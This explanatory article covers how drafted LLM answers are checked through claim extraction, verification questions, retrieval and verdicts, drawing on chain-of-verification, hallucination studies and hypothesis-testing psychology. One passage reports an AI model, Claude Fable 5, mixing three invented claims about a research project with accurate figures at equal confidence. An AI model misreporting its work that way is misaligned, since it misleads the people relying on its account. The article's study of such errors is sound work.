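# Writing verification questions and search queries that test a drafted claim

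## How a drafted answer is checked, from claim to verdict

A large language model writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, and what it writes can be fluent but false. One way to find the false parts of a finished answer, called the draft, is to turn its statements into questions for a model or queries for a search engine. A person or a program then compares the results with the draft's statements. How well this works depends heavily on the wording of the questions.

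The sentence "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" has one wrong word. Her 1911 prize was in Chemistry, and she had shared the Physics prize in 1903. Errors in real drafts often look like this. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit in which experts confirmed 59 entries as hallucinations, the field's name for plausible falsehoods. About two thirds of them misstated a numeric threshold or the strength or logic of a recommendation. Fabricated attributions were the rarest kind, at 10%.

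### Why a fluent draft can be wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such falsehoods to how developers train and grade models. They prove that the first stage of training, which fits a model to a huge body of text, produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. If the model sorts a test set of half valid statements and half random plausible errors by whether it gives each one more than a certain probability, the rate at which it writes errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it missorts. This bound weakens when there are few possible errors for each valid statement, or when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A model sorts spellings well because they follow patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training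 text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after this first stage.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score and never lowers it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Models that know far more still guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for accuracy on the firm's test of factual knowledge, but puts its "hallucination rate", the tendency to guess when it does not know, at 59%.

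Readers can't identify false claims by their tone either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 mixed three invented claims about a research project with accurate figures from its result files and stated them all with the same confidence. The author noticed inconsistencies and had to check the source documents to resolve them.

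A model that gets a fact wrong in a long answer may get it right when someone asks about that fact alone. The best-known evidence is in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method in which a model questions its own draft. The researchers asked Llama 65B, an open model of that year, for lists such as politicians born in Boston. Only about 17% of the names it produced were correct, but when they asked about each name separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Part of the gap arises because recalling a named person's birthplace is easier than finding people who fit a condition. The easier question is still useful for checking because it can expose a wrong name.

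In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 models the same 3,000 factual questions twice, once individually and once in groups of five within a longer request. Almost every model did better when the questions were asked individually. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Errors also clustered, and after three wrong facts in a row, the chance of getting the next one right was 24%. Some of this clustering may only reflect a model's weakness on certain topics. The models were also small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the drop may not be the same size in the largest systems.

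The same experiment shows that asking a second time has limited benefit. For roughly three quarters of the facts, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong, and in every model they were both wrong more often than both right. A narrow question helps a model retrieve something it has learned, but it doesn't help with a birthday the model never learned.

### The stages of a check

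Most systems divide the work in much the same way, though some merge neighbouring steps.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | the user's request | the draft |
| Claim extraction | the draft | claims: single statements that can be true or false |
| Question writing | a claim | verification questions or search queries |
| Answering or retrieval | a question or query | an answer, or passages of evidence |
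| Comparison | the claim and the answer or evidence | agreement, conflict or neither |
| Verdict | the result of the comparison | supported, refuted or not enough information |
| Revision | the draft and the verdicts | a corrected draft |

Mistakes at one stage in this table carry into later stages, which seldom repair them. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes one such fact-checking system, reports that errors in extracting claims, retrieving evidence or judging it are not self-correcting and directly affect the final verdict. So testing one stage gives little indication of how well the full sequence works. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on claim extraction, evidence retrieval and verdicts, and found significant discrepancies between a model's accuracy on ready-made claims and its competence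 over the full sequence.

Claim extraction can hide an error. Suppose the extractor turns the Curie sentence into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics." That claim is true, because she won the prize in 1903, so every later stage will confirm it while the false sentence stays in the draft. If the draft continues, "It was her second," nobody can look that claim up unless the extractor replaces the pronouns.

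The study behind *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long veterinary answers, included a manual inspection of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them. The inspection found problems in 11, including five shifts of meaning, three incomplete splits and two unresolved references. Correcting them barely changed the system's overall scores, but a shift of meaning can still matter to a reader who relies on the affected sentence.

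Another risk of splitting a complicated claim into parts is that a wrong label on one part can distort the overall verdict. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only if each part has evidence matched to it and a reliable label, and can otherwise make verdicts worse. Omissions are even harder to correct. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that a verifier can keep, demote or rescue the pieces of text that an extraction step selected, but cannot add one that the step missed.

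### Memory, search and code

The claim then needs a question or query to test it. A model usually writes this too, often through few-shot prompting, which places a few worked examples of the task before the new case. Dhuliawala and colleagues, for instance, showed their model sample biographies in which a verification question followed each fact.

A model can answer the question from memory, using only what it learned in training. This needs no tools and can expose the kind of slips that long answers produce. But if the model learned something false, the check may repeat it.

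A search query goes instead to a search engine or document store, which fetches the passages that best match it. This step is called retrieval. Sparse retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the query, while dense retrieval compares numerical representations of their meaning. Both draw evidence from outside the model, so they may find a fact missing from its memory. RARR has a model write such queries and judge the draft by the evidence they fetch. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) cites RARR as a forerunner of its own system. However, the evidence depends on the query, and a poor query can miss a page that would have shown whether the claim is true.

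Some claims can be checked by running code. FacTool, a system by Chern and colleagues, turns a calculation such as "30/3 = 10" into a line of Python that returns true or false. The result doesn't depend on what a model remembers or what a website contains. But it settles only the arithmetic, and whether dividing 30 by 3 was the right step in solving the problem is a separate claim. Calculation also can't establish facts such as the field of Curie's prize.

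### Four checks of one sentence

Even a claim as short as the one about Curie leaves a choice of wording. Here are four checks that a person or a model might plausibly write:

- "Did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?"
- "What work earned Marie Curie the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?"
- "In which field did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?"
- the search string "Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize Physics"

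"Did Marie Curie win…" is a closed question, which states the claim and asks for a yes or no. "What work earned…" asks about her research but assumes the field of the prize. Any direct answer accepts this assumption, which is called a presupposition. "In which field…" is an open question. It is the only one of the four that omits the doubtful value, "Physics", so the answerer has to supply the field. The search string gives a search engine six terms to match, one of them wrong, and pages about the 1903 Physics prize may match it fairly well.

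### From evidence to verdict

If the answer to the open question is "Chemistry", it conflicts with the claim, and the verdict is "refuted". If retrieval instead returns a page that mentions Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize but doesn't name the field, the correct verdict on that page alone is "not enough information". Such a page is easy to mistake for support because it has the right person, prize and year.

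Models sometimes judge a claim to be supported when its source contradicts or doesn't mention it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports tests in which models received the full text of a court opinion and a claim about it. Overall, the models marked as supported 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't mention. A failed search cannot explain these errors, because the models had the whole opinion.

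In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured errors from retrieval and judgement separately. They ran 293 claims through a fact-checker built on one open model with 9 billion parameters. They first used small document stores that held only passages human annotators had selected, so almost any search would succeed. A single pass retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the model had all the evidence.

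One of the claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that refutes this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule requires a supporting passage for every "supported" verdict, so it changed this one to "not enough information". When the researchers ran the same 293 requests again, 20 returned a different verdict.

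Searching is harder than the results from the small stores suggest, because those stores were designed to make it easy. The same system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search some 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from real-world debate, large collections of archived web pages. A model can't use a passage that the search misses, but most of the fall on the Wikipedia claims had a different cause. Annotators had labelled 65 of these claims "not enough information", yet the model declared 48 of them supported or refuted once it had pages on their subject to read. Some of those verdicts may be right, since the full encyclopedia can contain evidence that the annotators missed. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the court opinions, where models mistook text on a related matter for text that settled the claim.

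### Revision and the cost of false alarms

Revision rewrites the claims that fail the check, so a wrong verdict can damage a true sentence. In the cardiology audit, 284 of 606 flagged instances were true hallucinations and 235 were errors by the verifier. The rest were mismatches between guideline versions or deviations between sources. A system that rewrote every flagged passage would have changed 235 of them only because the verifier was wrong.

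Precision is the share of a system's results that are correct. Here it is the share of flags that point to a real hallucination, which is 284 out of 606, or 47%. The 17% for Llama's lists is also a precision, the share of listed names that are correct. Recall is the share of the things a system should find that it does find. For a checker, that is the share of all the false claims in the drafts that it flags. Recall can't be calculated from the flags alone, because they don't include the false claims the checker missed.

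The F1 score combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, and it stays close to the lower of the two. If one sentence in ten of a draft is false and a checker flags every sentence, the checker has perfect recall, 10% precision, and an F1 of about 18%.

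## When an answer counts for or against a claim

Someone checking the sentence about Marie Curie's 1911 prize might ask a model, "Did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize in Physics?" A well-informed model would say yes whether the 1911 prize was in Physics or Chemistry, because her 1903 prize was in Physics, so the answer isn't evidence for either field.

An answer bears on a claim only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. To judge a question, a checker therefore has to consider what the answerer would probably say if the claim were true and, as people often forget, what it would probably say if the claim were false.

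### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio of an answer measures its diagnosticity. It is the answer's probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An answer counts for the claim if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1. A ratio of 1 means that the answer has no bearing on the claim.

Bayes' rule gives the resulting change in belief. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.7 becomes 7 to 3, or 2.33:

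odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Psychologists have used "diagnosticity" in more than one sense, as Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) explain in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*. The term can apply to an answer already received, which has its own likelihood ratio, or to a question not yet answered, which has to be judged by the average strength of evidence its possible answers would provide, weighted by how probable each answer is. A question can have a low average even though one of its possible answers would be strong evidence.

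### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 70% of the claims in a draft are true, and a checker can test each one with a closed question or an open one. The closed question gets a "yes" 95% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The 60% is high because the answerer often agrees with whatever the question states, a habit researchers have measured in real models. The open question gets an answer matching the claim 85% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The first figure is below 100% because the answerer sometimes fails to recall the right value, and the second is above zero because it sometimes makes the same mistake as the draft.

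| | Closed question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an answer that agrees with the claim | 1.58 | 8.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of an answer that disagrees | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Probability that the claim is true after agreement | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Probability that the claim is true after disagreement | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| False claims caught | 40% | 90% |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% |
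| Expected information gain | 0.13 bits | 0.39 bits |

For the closed question, a "yes" gives odds of 2.33 × 1.58 = 3.69, which raises the checker's probability only from 0.7 to 0.79. A match on the open question gives odds of 19.8, or a probability of 0.95.

In a batch of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be false. The closed question would miss 180 of them and the open question 30. But the open question would also flag 105 true claims, against 35 for the closed one. Switching from the closed question to the open one would therefore catch 150 more errors but raise 70 more false alarms. If a false alarm did more than about twice as much harm as a missed error, the closed question would be the better choice, even with its bias towards "yes". False alarms could be that harmful where a system automatically rewrites every flagged claim.

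A "no" to the closed question is also slightly stronger evidence against a claim than a mismatch on the open question, because this answerer very rarely says no to a true claim. The closed question's weakness is that the answerer seldom says no at all.

Expected information gain combines these possibilities in one number. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a claim with probability p of being true, entropy is

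H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the matter is certain. At a probability of 0.7, it is 0.88 bits. The gain from a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, weighting each possible answer by its probability. The closed question leaves an average of 0.75 bits of uncertainty, and the open question leaves 0.49.

The questions rank in the same order under other averages, such as the expected likelihood ratio that Doherty and colleagues use. This average inverts any ratio below 1 so that evidence in either direction counts equally. It is 2.6 for the closed question and 7.6 for the open one.

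The result also depends on how likely the claim was to be correct before the check. In the lists that Llama 65B wrote for Dhuliawala and colleagues, about 17% of the names were correct. If the hypothetical answer rates applied there, a "yes" to the closed question would raise a name's chance of being correct from 17% to 24%, and a match on the open question would raise it to 64%.

Repeating a weak question doesn't easily make up for its weakness. Five "yes" answers, each with a ratio of 1.58, would together outweigh one match on the open question only if the answerer's errors were independent. A model that says yes to a false claim because it learned something false will probably say yes again.

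An open question can also fail to distinguish true claims from false ones. Suppose a draft gives a stranger's birthday, and an answerer with no information about it picks a random date. The check will flag more than 99% of false birthdays, but also more than 99% of true ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a disagreement is no evidence against the draft. Diagnosticity depends on both the question and the answerer, and the only way to learn how often a check flags true and false claims is to try it on claims already known to be one or the other.

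### Relevance, an expected "yes" and diagnosticity

A relevant question is about the same subject as the claim, but that doesn't make it diagnostic. A question also isn't diagnostic just because its answer will probably be "yes" if the claim is true.

An experiment by Skov and Sherman from 1986, which Doherty and colleagues review, separates the three. Participants had to find out whether an invisible creature on an imaginary planet was a Glom or a Fizo, and they knew how common various features were in each group. In one set of figures for this task, 68% of Gloms and 72% of Fizos have gills. "Do you have gills?" is relevant and will usually get a "yes", but the answer hardly helps to tell the two groups apart. "Do you gurgle a lot?" is much better, because 90% of Gloms do and only 50% of Fizos do.

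Ten percent of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops, while 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle. Someone who suspects a creature is a Glom should expect a "no" to a question about hula hoops and a "yes" to one about gurgling. The two questions are equally diagnostic, because in each case the expected answer favours Glom by a ratio of 1.8 and the other answer favours Fizo by a ratio of 5.

Suppose a draft says that Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was in Physics. If the draft is right, "Was Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" should get a "yes", and "Was it in Chemistry?" should get a "no". Either question would be enough if the answerer were perfectly reliable. If the answerer leaned towards "yes", asking about Physics would miss errors and asking about Chemistry would raise false alarms.

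### Wason's number game

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment in which a question could get any number of encouraging answers and still test nothing. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, wrote down their reasons, and learned whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

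One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All of them fitted, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. But any set that adds two each time also fits Wason's rule, so each "yes" had a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two rules. A set such as 1-4-9 would have separated them, because it breaks her rule and fits Wason's. She tried that set after four wrong announcements, and then gave the right answer.

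Only six students were right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The six had tried 1.79 sets that conflicted with their written reasons for each one that agreed. The ratio for the other 22 was 0.24, and 15 of them had tried no conflicting sets.

Wason saw this as a failure to try to prove oneself wrong, and later writers often called it confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, describing the students as following a positive test strategy, or testing cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is right. This differs from avoiding evidence against the hypothesis, because a positive test can fail.

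Whether it can depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose a player guesses "increasing by two":

- If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", no positive test can expose the mistake.
- If it is "three even numbers", the positive test 1-3-5 would expose it, and so would 4-6-2, which breaks the guess.
- If it is "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test such as 1-3-5 can do so. Every set that breaks the guess breaks the real rule as well.

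Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to reveal an error when the player does not know the truth. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out a share of about the same size. Then

chance that a positive test falsifies = chance that a negative test falsifies × (1 − t) / t

When one case in ten has a property, a positive test is nine times as likely to reveal a mistake as a negative one. Someone with a theory about who catches a rare disease will learn more by examining people in the supposed risk group, many of whom may be healthy, than by looking for patients among everyone else. This reasoning assumes that the guess and the truth cover similar shares of cases. Positive testing fails on Wason's task, even though the real rule covers only about a sixth of all possible sets, because the guess "increasing by two"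 covers a far smaller share.

This defence also applies to closed verification questions. Asking whether Curie won the 1911 Physics prize is a positive test, and expecting a "yes" is a problem only if the answerer would also say yes to a false claim.

### Interviewers who chose leading questions

Unlike Wason's experimenter, who gave error-free answers, people make mistakes, and the wording of a question can change what they say. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked 58 women at the University of Minnesota to choose 12 questions from a list of 26 to find out whether a stranger was an extravert or, in the other condition, an introvert. Student judges had classed 11 of the questions as ones people would typically ask someone they already knew was an extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", and 10 as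 ones they would typically ask a known introvert, such as "What factors make it hard for you to really open up to people?"

Participants testing for extraversion chose more of the extravert questions, and those testing for introversion chose more of the introvert ones. Telling them that the hypothesis came from the stranger's own personality test made no noticeable difference. In a later study, some participants learned that 23 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and others learned that only 7 were. Both groups understood the figures and adjusted their estimates, but they chose much the same questions.

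The researchers offered $25 for the most informative set of questions, but this did not weaken the preference either. Only two participants had planned equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and a coin toss decided which of them got the prize.

In another of the studies, 20 interviewers tested whether their partner was an extravert and 20 tested whether their partner was an introvert, each with a different partner. Twelve judges who didn't know the hypotheses then heard only the recorded answers. They rated the people tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than those tested for introversion. The pairing was random, so the difference came from the interview.

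The party question assumes that the person sometimes wants to liven things up, and an introvert can easily answer it. Klayman and Ha therefore blame the choice of question, not positive testing. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test for introversion, but a sociable person can say no to it. A leading question can also mislead people who only overhear it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers assume the questioner had a reason for asking, and so treat the question itself as evidence about the person being asked.

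Critics replied that Snyder and Swann had given people a poor list of questions to choose from. Several later experiments, including the one with Gloms and Fizos, found that people do prefer diagnostic questions when they can see how each answer relates to both hypotheses. Swann and Toni Giuliano answered some of these objections in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction* (1987). They had 49 students write their own questions. Those testing for extraversion wrote an average of 3.5 questions to which a "yes" would indicate extraversion and 0.5 to which a "yes" would indicate introversion.

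The students testing for introversion also wrote more extravert questions than introvert ones, by 2.3 to 0.8, so this result differs from the old one it resembles. None of the questions were as restrictive as those on the 1978 list. For example, "Would you be inclined to liven things up at a party?" can be answered "no".

Even so, people may say yes too readily. Swann and Giuliano cite a study in which people answered "yes" to 82% of questions such as "Do you think you are popular with people?", and others answered "yes" to 74% of questions such as "Do you ever feel ill at ease and awkward?" If the two groups were alike, an average of at least 56% of people would say yes to both questions in such a pair. An interviewer could then find support for either hypothesis about the same person.

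Another of their experiments may explain why people pick such questions. Students who had just been testing for extraversion rated extravert questions as more informative than introvert ones, by 4.18 to 3.72 on a five-point scale. Those testing for introversion rated the introvert questions as more informative. Both groups rated the same questions, so at least part of the difference came from how the students saw them. Someone trying to write a diagnostic question can therefore write one that merely suits the hypothesis.

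Doherty and colleagues explain much of this conflicting evidence by the information people were given. People choose well when a task shows them how probable an answer is under both hypotheses, but when they have to seek out one of those probabilities themselves, they often don't think of it. In an earlier study by Kern and Doherty, advanced medical students learned that 84% of patients with one disease had a rash, and could uncover one more figure to help them decide between that disease and another. Only the share of patients with the other disease who had a rash would have given them a likelihood ratio. Just 11 of 65 students picked the equivalent figure in both problems they received.

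A person or model writing a verification question is usually in the students' position. The draft supplies the hypothesis, but nothing supplies the answer to expect if it is false. Naming a specific alternative may help. Trope and Mackie found in 1987 that people wrote diagnostic questions when an experimenter specified the alternative, but not when the experimenter left it open. For the Curie sentence, a writer who thinks "Physics, or else Chemistry" will see that asking whether she won a Nobel Prize would not distinguish the two.

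### Language models in the number game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's game. Each of the 80 test games started with three numbers that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −1, −21, −81 are all negative, all end in the digit 1, are in descending order, and have the smallest number last. The model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers to test, learned whether they fitted the hidden rule, and guessed again, for 45 rounds. It received no feedback on its guesses.

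To measure how often a model's tests conflicted with its guess, the researchers had another model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the proposed numbers fit. They then divided the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones, much as Wason had. The measure is somewhat noisy. When they had one model restate its guess ten times from the same point in a game, the new versions agreed with the original 82% of the time on average.

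The results list eleven models, but only eight are distinct, because the researchers ran three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 both with and without its thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. With the plain instructions, all eleven favoured compatible tests, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, among both the thinking and the non-thinking models.

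The researchers then tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one feature of an example, construct a set with the opposite feature and see whether that set still fits. In Dual-Goal, it has to discover two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. Together these raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

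That average covers only the six models in thinking mode. Over all eleven, the success rate rose from about 32% to 39%, and the five without thinking stayed at about 19%. Dual-Goal reduced the success rate of the largest Qwen3 without thinking from 33% to 10%. Advice to consider counterexamples evidently helps a model that can reason about how to use it, but may distract one that has to answer immediately.

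Thinking mode raised success in all three sizes of Qwen3, but the ratio of incompatible tests fell sharply.

| Qwen3 model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 14 billion | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 32 billion | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The ratio cannot measure how good the tests are. Suppose the guess is "descending" and the hidden rule is "all negative". The set 1-2-3 is incompatible with the guess, but it breaks both rules, so the answer "no" doesn't distinguish them. The set 3-2-1 is compatible with the guess, but the answer is still "no" because the numbers aren't negative, which shows that the guess is wrong. The experiment does not show whether a model that reasons chooses better tests of either kind or draws better conclusions from the results.

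It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement from the special instructions came from the change in testing. Jhaveri and colleagues note that their hidden rules are generally broad, which is when Klayman and Ha would expect incompatible tests to help. With narrower rules, the same advice might help less.

The habit did carry over to other tasks. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on games the models had played under the Think-in-Opposites instructions, but left the instructions out of the training data. Both models then did better at working out which objects switch on a machine. On competition mathematics problems that allowed retries after a wrong answer, the smaller model's final score rose from 33% to 60%. The larger model's rose from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may test their guesses differently.

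### From number rules to factual claims

Some claims have the same structure as Wason's rule. "Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes" is false, since Linus Pauling and several others have done it. Looking up Curie's prizes will confirm that she won two, but not whether anyone else did. The useful question is "Who has won more than one Nobel Prize?" Checkers can make the same mistake with other claims that use words such as "all", "never" and "only", because these claims cover many cases and a checker can keep finding ones that fit.

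The claim about Curie's 1911 prize covers a single case, so a checker can ask which field it was in, whereas a player in the number game has to infer the rule from examples. The player also invents the hypothesis and can replace it after every round, while a fact-checker has to judge a claim that the draft has already fixed. Because the game's feedback is always correct, a single "yes" to 1-4-9 disproves "add two each time". A model's answer or a web page can be wrong, so one conflicting answer only makes a factual claim less likely to be true.

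For these reasons, the 14-point rise under the special instructions can't be used to predict how such instructions would affect fact-checking. Jhaveri and colleagues leave question answering to future work. Experiments with search agents that start from a wrong hypothesis are closer to fact-checking. The arithmetic from the number game still applies, however: if a question would get the same answer whether the claim was true or false, asking it cannot reveal an error.

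## Open questions, yes/no questions and answering without the draft

A draft's error can reach the checking answer through the draft itself or through the wording of the question. Suppose the model that drafted the false sentence about Marie Curie's 1911 prize now has to answer "In which field did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?" If the draft is still in its input, the model can copy "Physics" from it. Independent answering, which means answering without access to the draft, prevents this. But the question "Did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" contains the error even if the model can't see the draft. An open question avoids this problem, as long as it has no false presupposition.

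Chain-of-verification, the method of Dhuliawala and colleagues, uses both remedies, and its experiments vary them separately.

### Chain-of-verification, step by step

One model does all the work, without search or other tools. It drafts an answer, plans verification questions, answers them and rewrites the draft.

The planning prompt for biographies contains three worked examples that pair each fact in a passage with a verification question. The model then does the same for its own draft, one sentence at a time. This pairing makes it harder for the model to skip a fact, but the model can still word the questions as it likes. For a draft that dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, a suitable question is "When did the Mexican American war start and end?", which omits both dates.

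The method has four variants:

- Joint: a single prompt produces the questions and the answers together, so the model writes every answer with the draft in view.
- Two-step: a second prompt, which contains the questions but not the draft, produces the answers.
- Factored: each question gets a prompt of its own, so one wrong answer can't influence the next either.
- Factor+revise: this adds a cross-check to the factored variant. For each question, another prompt shows the model the original fact beside the new answer, and the model marks the fact as consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent.

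In the final step, the model is given its original passage with the questions and answers, and rewrites the passage to fit both. The prompt introduces the answers with the words "From another source", although the same model wrote the passage, questions and answers.

In one illustration, the draft on the Mexican–American War mentions Texas's "de facto secession in the 1835 Texas Revolution". The model answers "When did Texas secede from Mexico?" with "1836", the cross-check finds a conflict, and the rewritten passage ends before mentioning the secession. The rewrite also drops a correct statement from the same clause, that Mexico still considered Texas part of its territory, although none of the questions tested it.

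### What the variants gained and lost

The main experiments used Llama 65B. For the 56 lists of people by profession and birthplace, the researchers checked the names against Wikidata, an open database. Precision rose from 17% in the drafts to 29% with the joint variant, 32% with the factored variant and 36% with the two-step variant.

The two-step variant cut the average number of wrong names per answer by about three quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of correct names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The gain depends on the model answering individual questions more accurately than it writes lists. The model still got about 30% of those questions wrong, which probably explains some of the lost correct names.

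On 55 harder lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, precision rose from 12% to 15% (joint), 21% (two-step) and 22% (factored). Some of the published counts for this test don't match these percentages. For example, the two-step variant reportedly left 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong names per answer, which would be a precision of 49%. The factored variant did better than the two-step variant on this test but worse on the other, so it's unclear whether hiding the answers from one another, as well as from the draft, helps.

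Checking a draft can add correct content as well as remove errors. On 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, the factored variant raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%. One likely reason is that the answer to "Who invented the printing press?" can replace a wrong name with the right one, while checking a list mostly removes names.

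The researchers scored biographies with FactScore, the percentage of a text's separate facts that an automated checker with access to documents judges to be supported. The values in the last two columns below are approximate because they are products of the published averages.

| Version | FactScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
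| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

On this task, hiding the draft and separating the questions added 2.9 points to the joint score. The biggest improvement, another 7.7 points, came from having the model explicitly compare each answer with the draft, which also kept more of the supported facts. The two steps probably work together, because a comparison can only find a conflict if the new answer differs from the old one.

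In the 2024 version of their paper, Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the biography test with OpenAI's GPT-3. Factor+revise raised its FactScore from 45.3 to 68.6 and cut the facts per biography from 15.6 to 9.0. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, a rival method that detects errors by looking for inconsistencies among several of the model's answers. At its strictest setting, it scored 76.5 but left only three facts per biography. A method can easily get a high FactScore by deleting almost everything, so the score needs to be read alongside the number of facts.

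The method takes one prompt for the draft, one for each sentence and two for each fact. A ten-sentence biography with 16 facts would need 43 prompts, though many can run at the same time.

The same team ran this second test, and GPT-3 is also an old model. The gain could be quite different in a current model. A model that makes fewer mistakes in long answers has less to gain from a second, narrower question.

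### A small test of open wording

Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared three kinds of verification question on the 55 harder lists: a fixed template ("Does X answer the question"), yes/no questions that the model wrote, and open questions that the model wrote. The figures are precision after checking.

| Question | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no | 0.15 | 0.19 |
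| Open | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The two routes would produce this pattern. Open wording made no difference while the model could see the draft, but it helped once the draft was hidden. The evidence is weak, though. The factored variant left about two names per answer, or some 110 in all, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to three or four names. If the names were independent, each precision figure would have a sampling error of about four points. The order in the table could easily be due to chance, and the results come from one model on one kind of task.

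The paper adds two examples from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model correctly answered "When was Fumio Kishida born?" with July 29, 1957, but it answered yes to "Was Fumio Kishida born on July 27, 1957?" It also correctly placed the birth of John F. Kennedy Jr. in Washington, D.C., but it answered "Was JFK Jr born in Boston, MA?" by saying he was born in Boston, then in the next sentence placed his birth at a hospital in Washington.

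These examples show that a model can state a fact correctly in one answer and still agree with a false version of it in another. The researchers picked them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Newer models lean both ways

In several measurements from 2025 and 2026, models leaned toward disagreeing with what a question stated. If they generally agreed instead, yes/no questions would mainly miss errors.

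Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models classification tasks on legal texts. The neutral wording asked them to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", while the yes/no wording asked whether the first label applied, so that "no" was equivalent to choosing the second. In English, the yes/no wording increased the number of answers equivalent to the second label by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, the number rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394 answers. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

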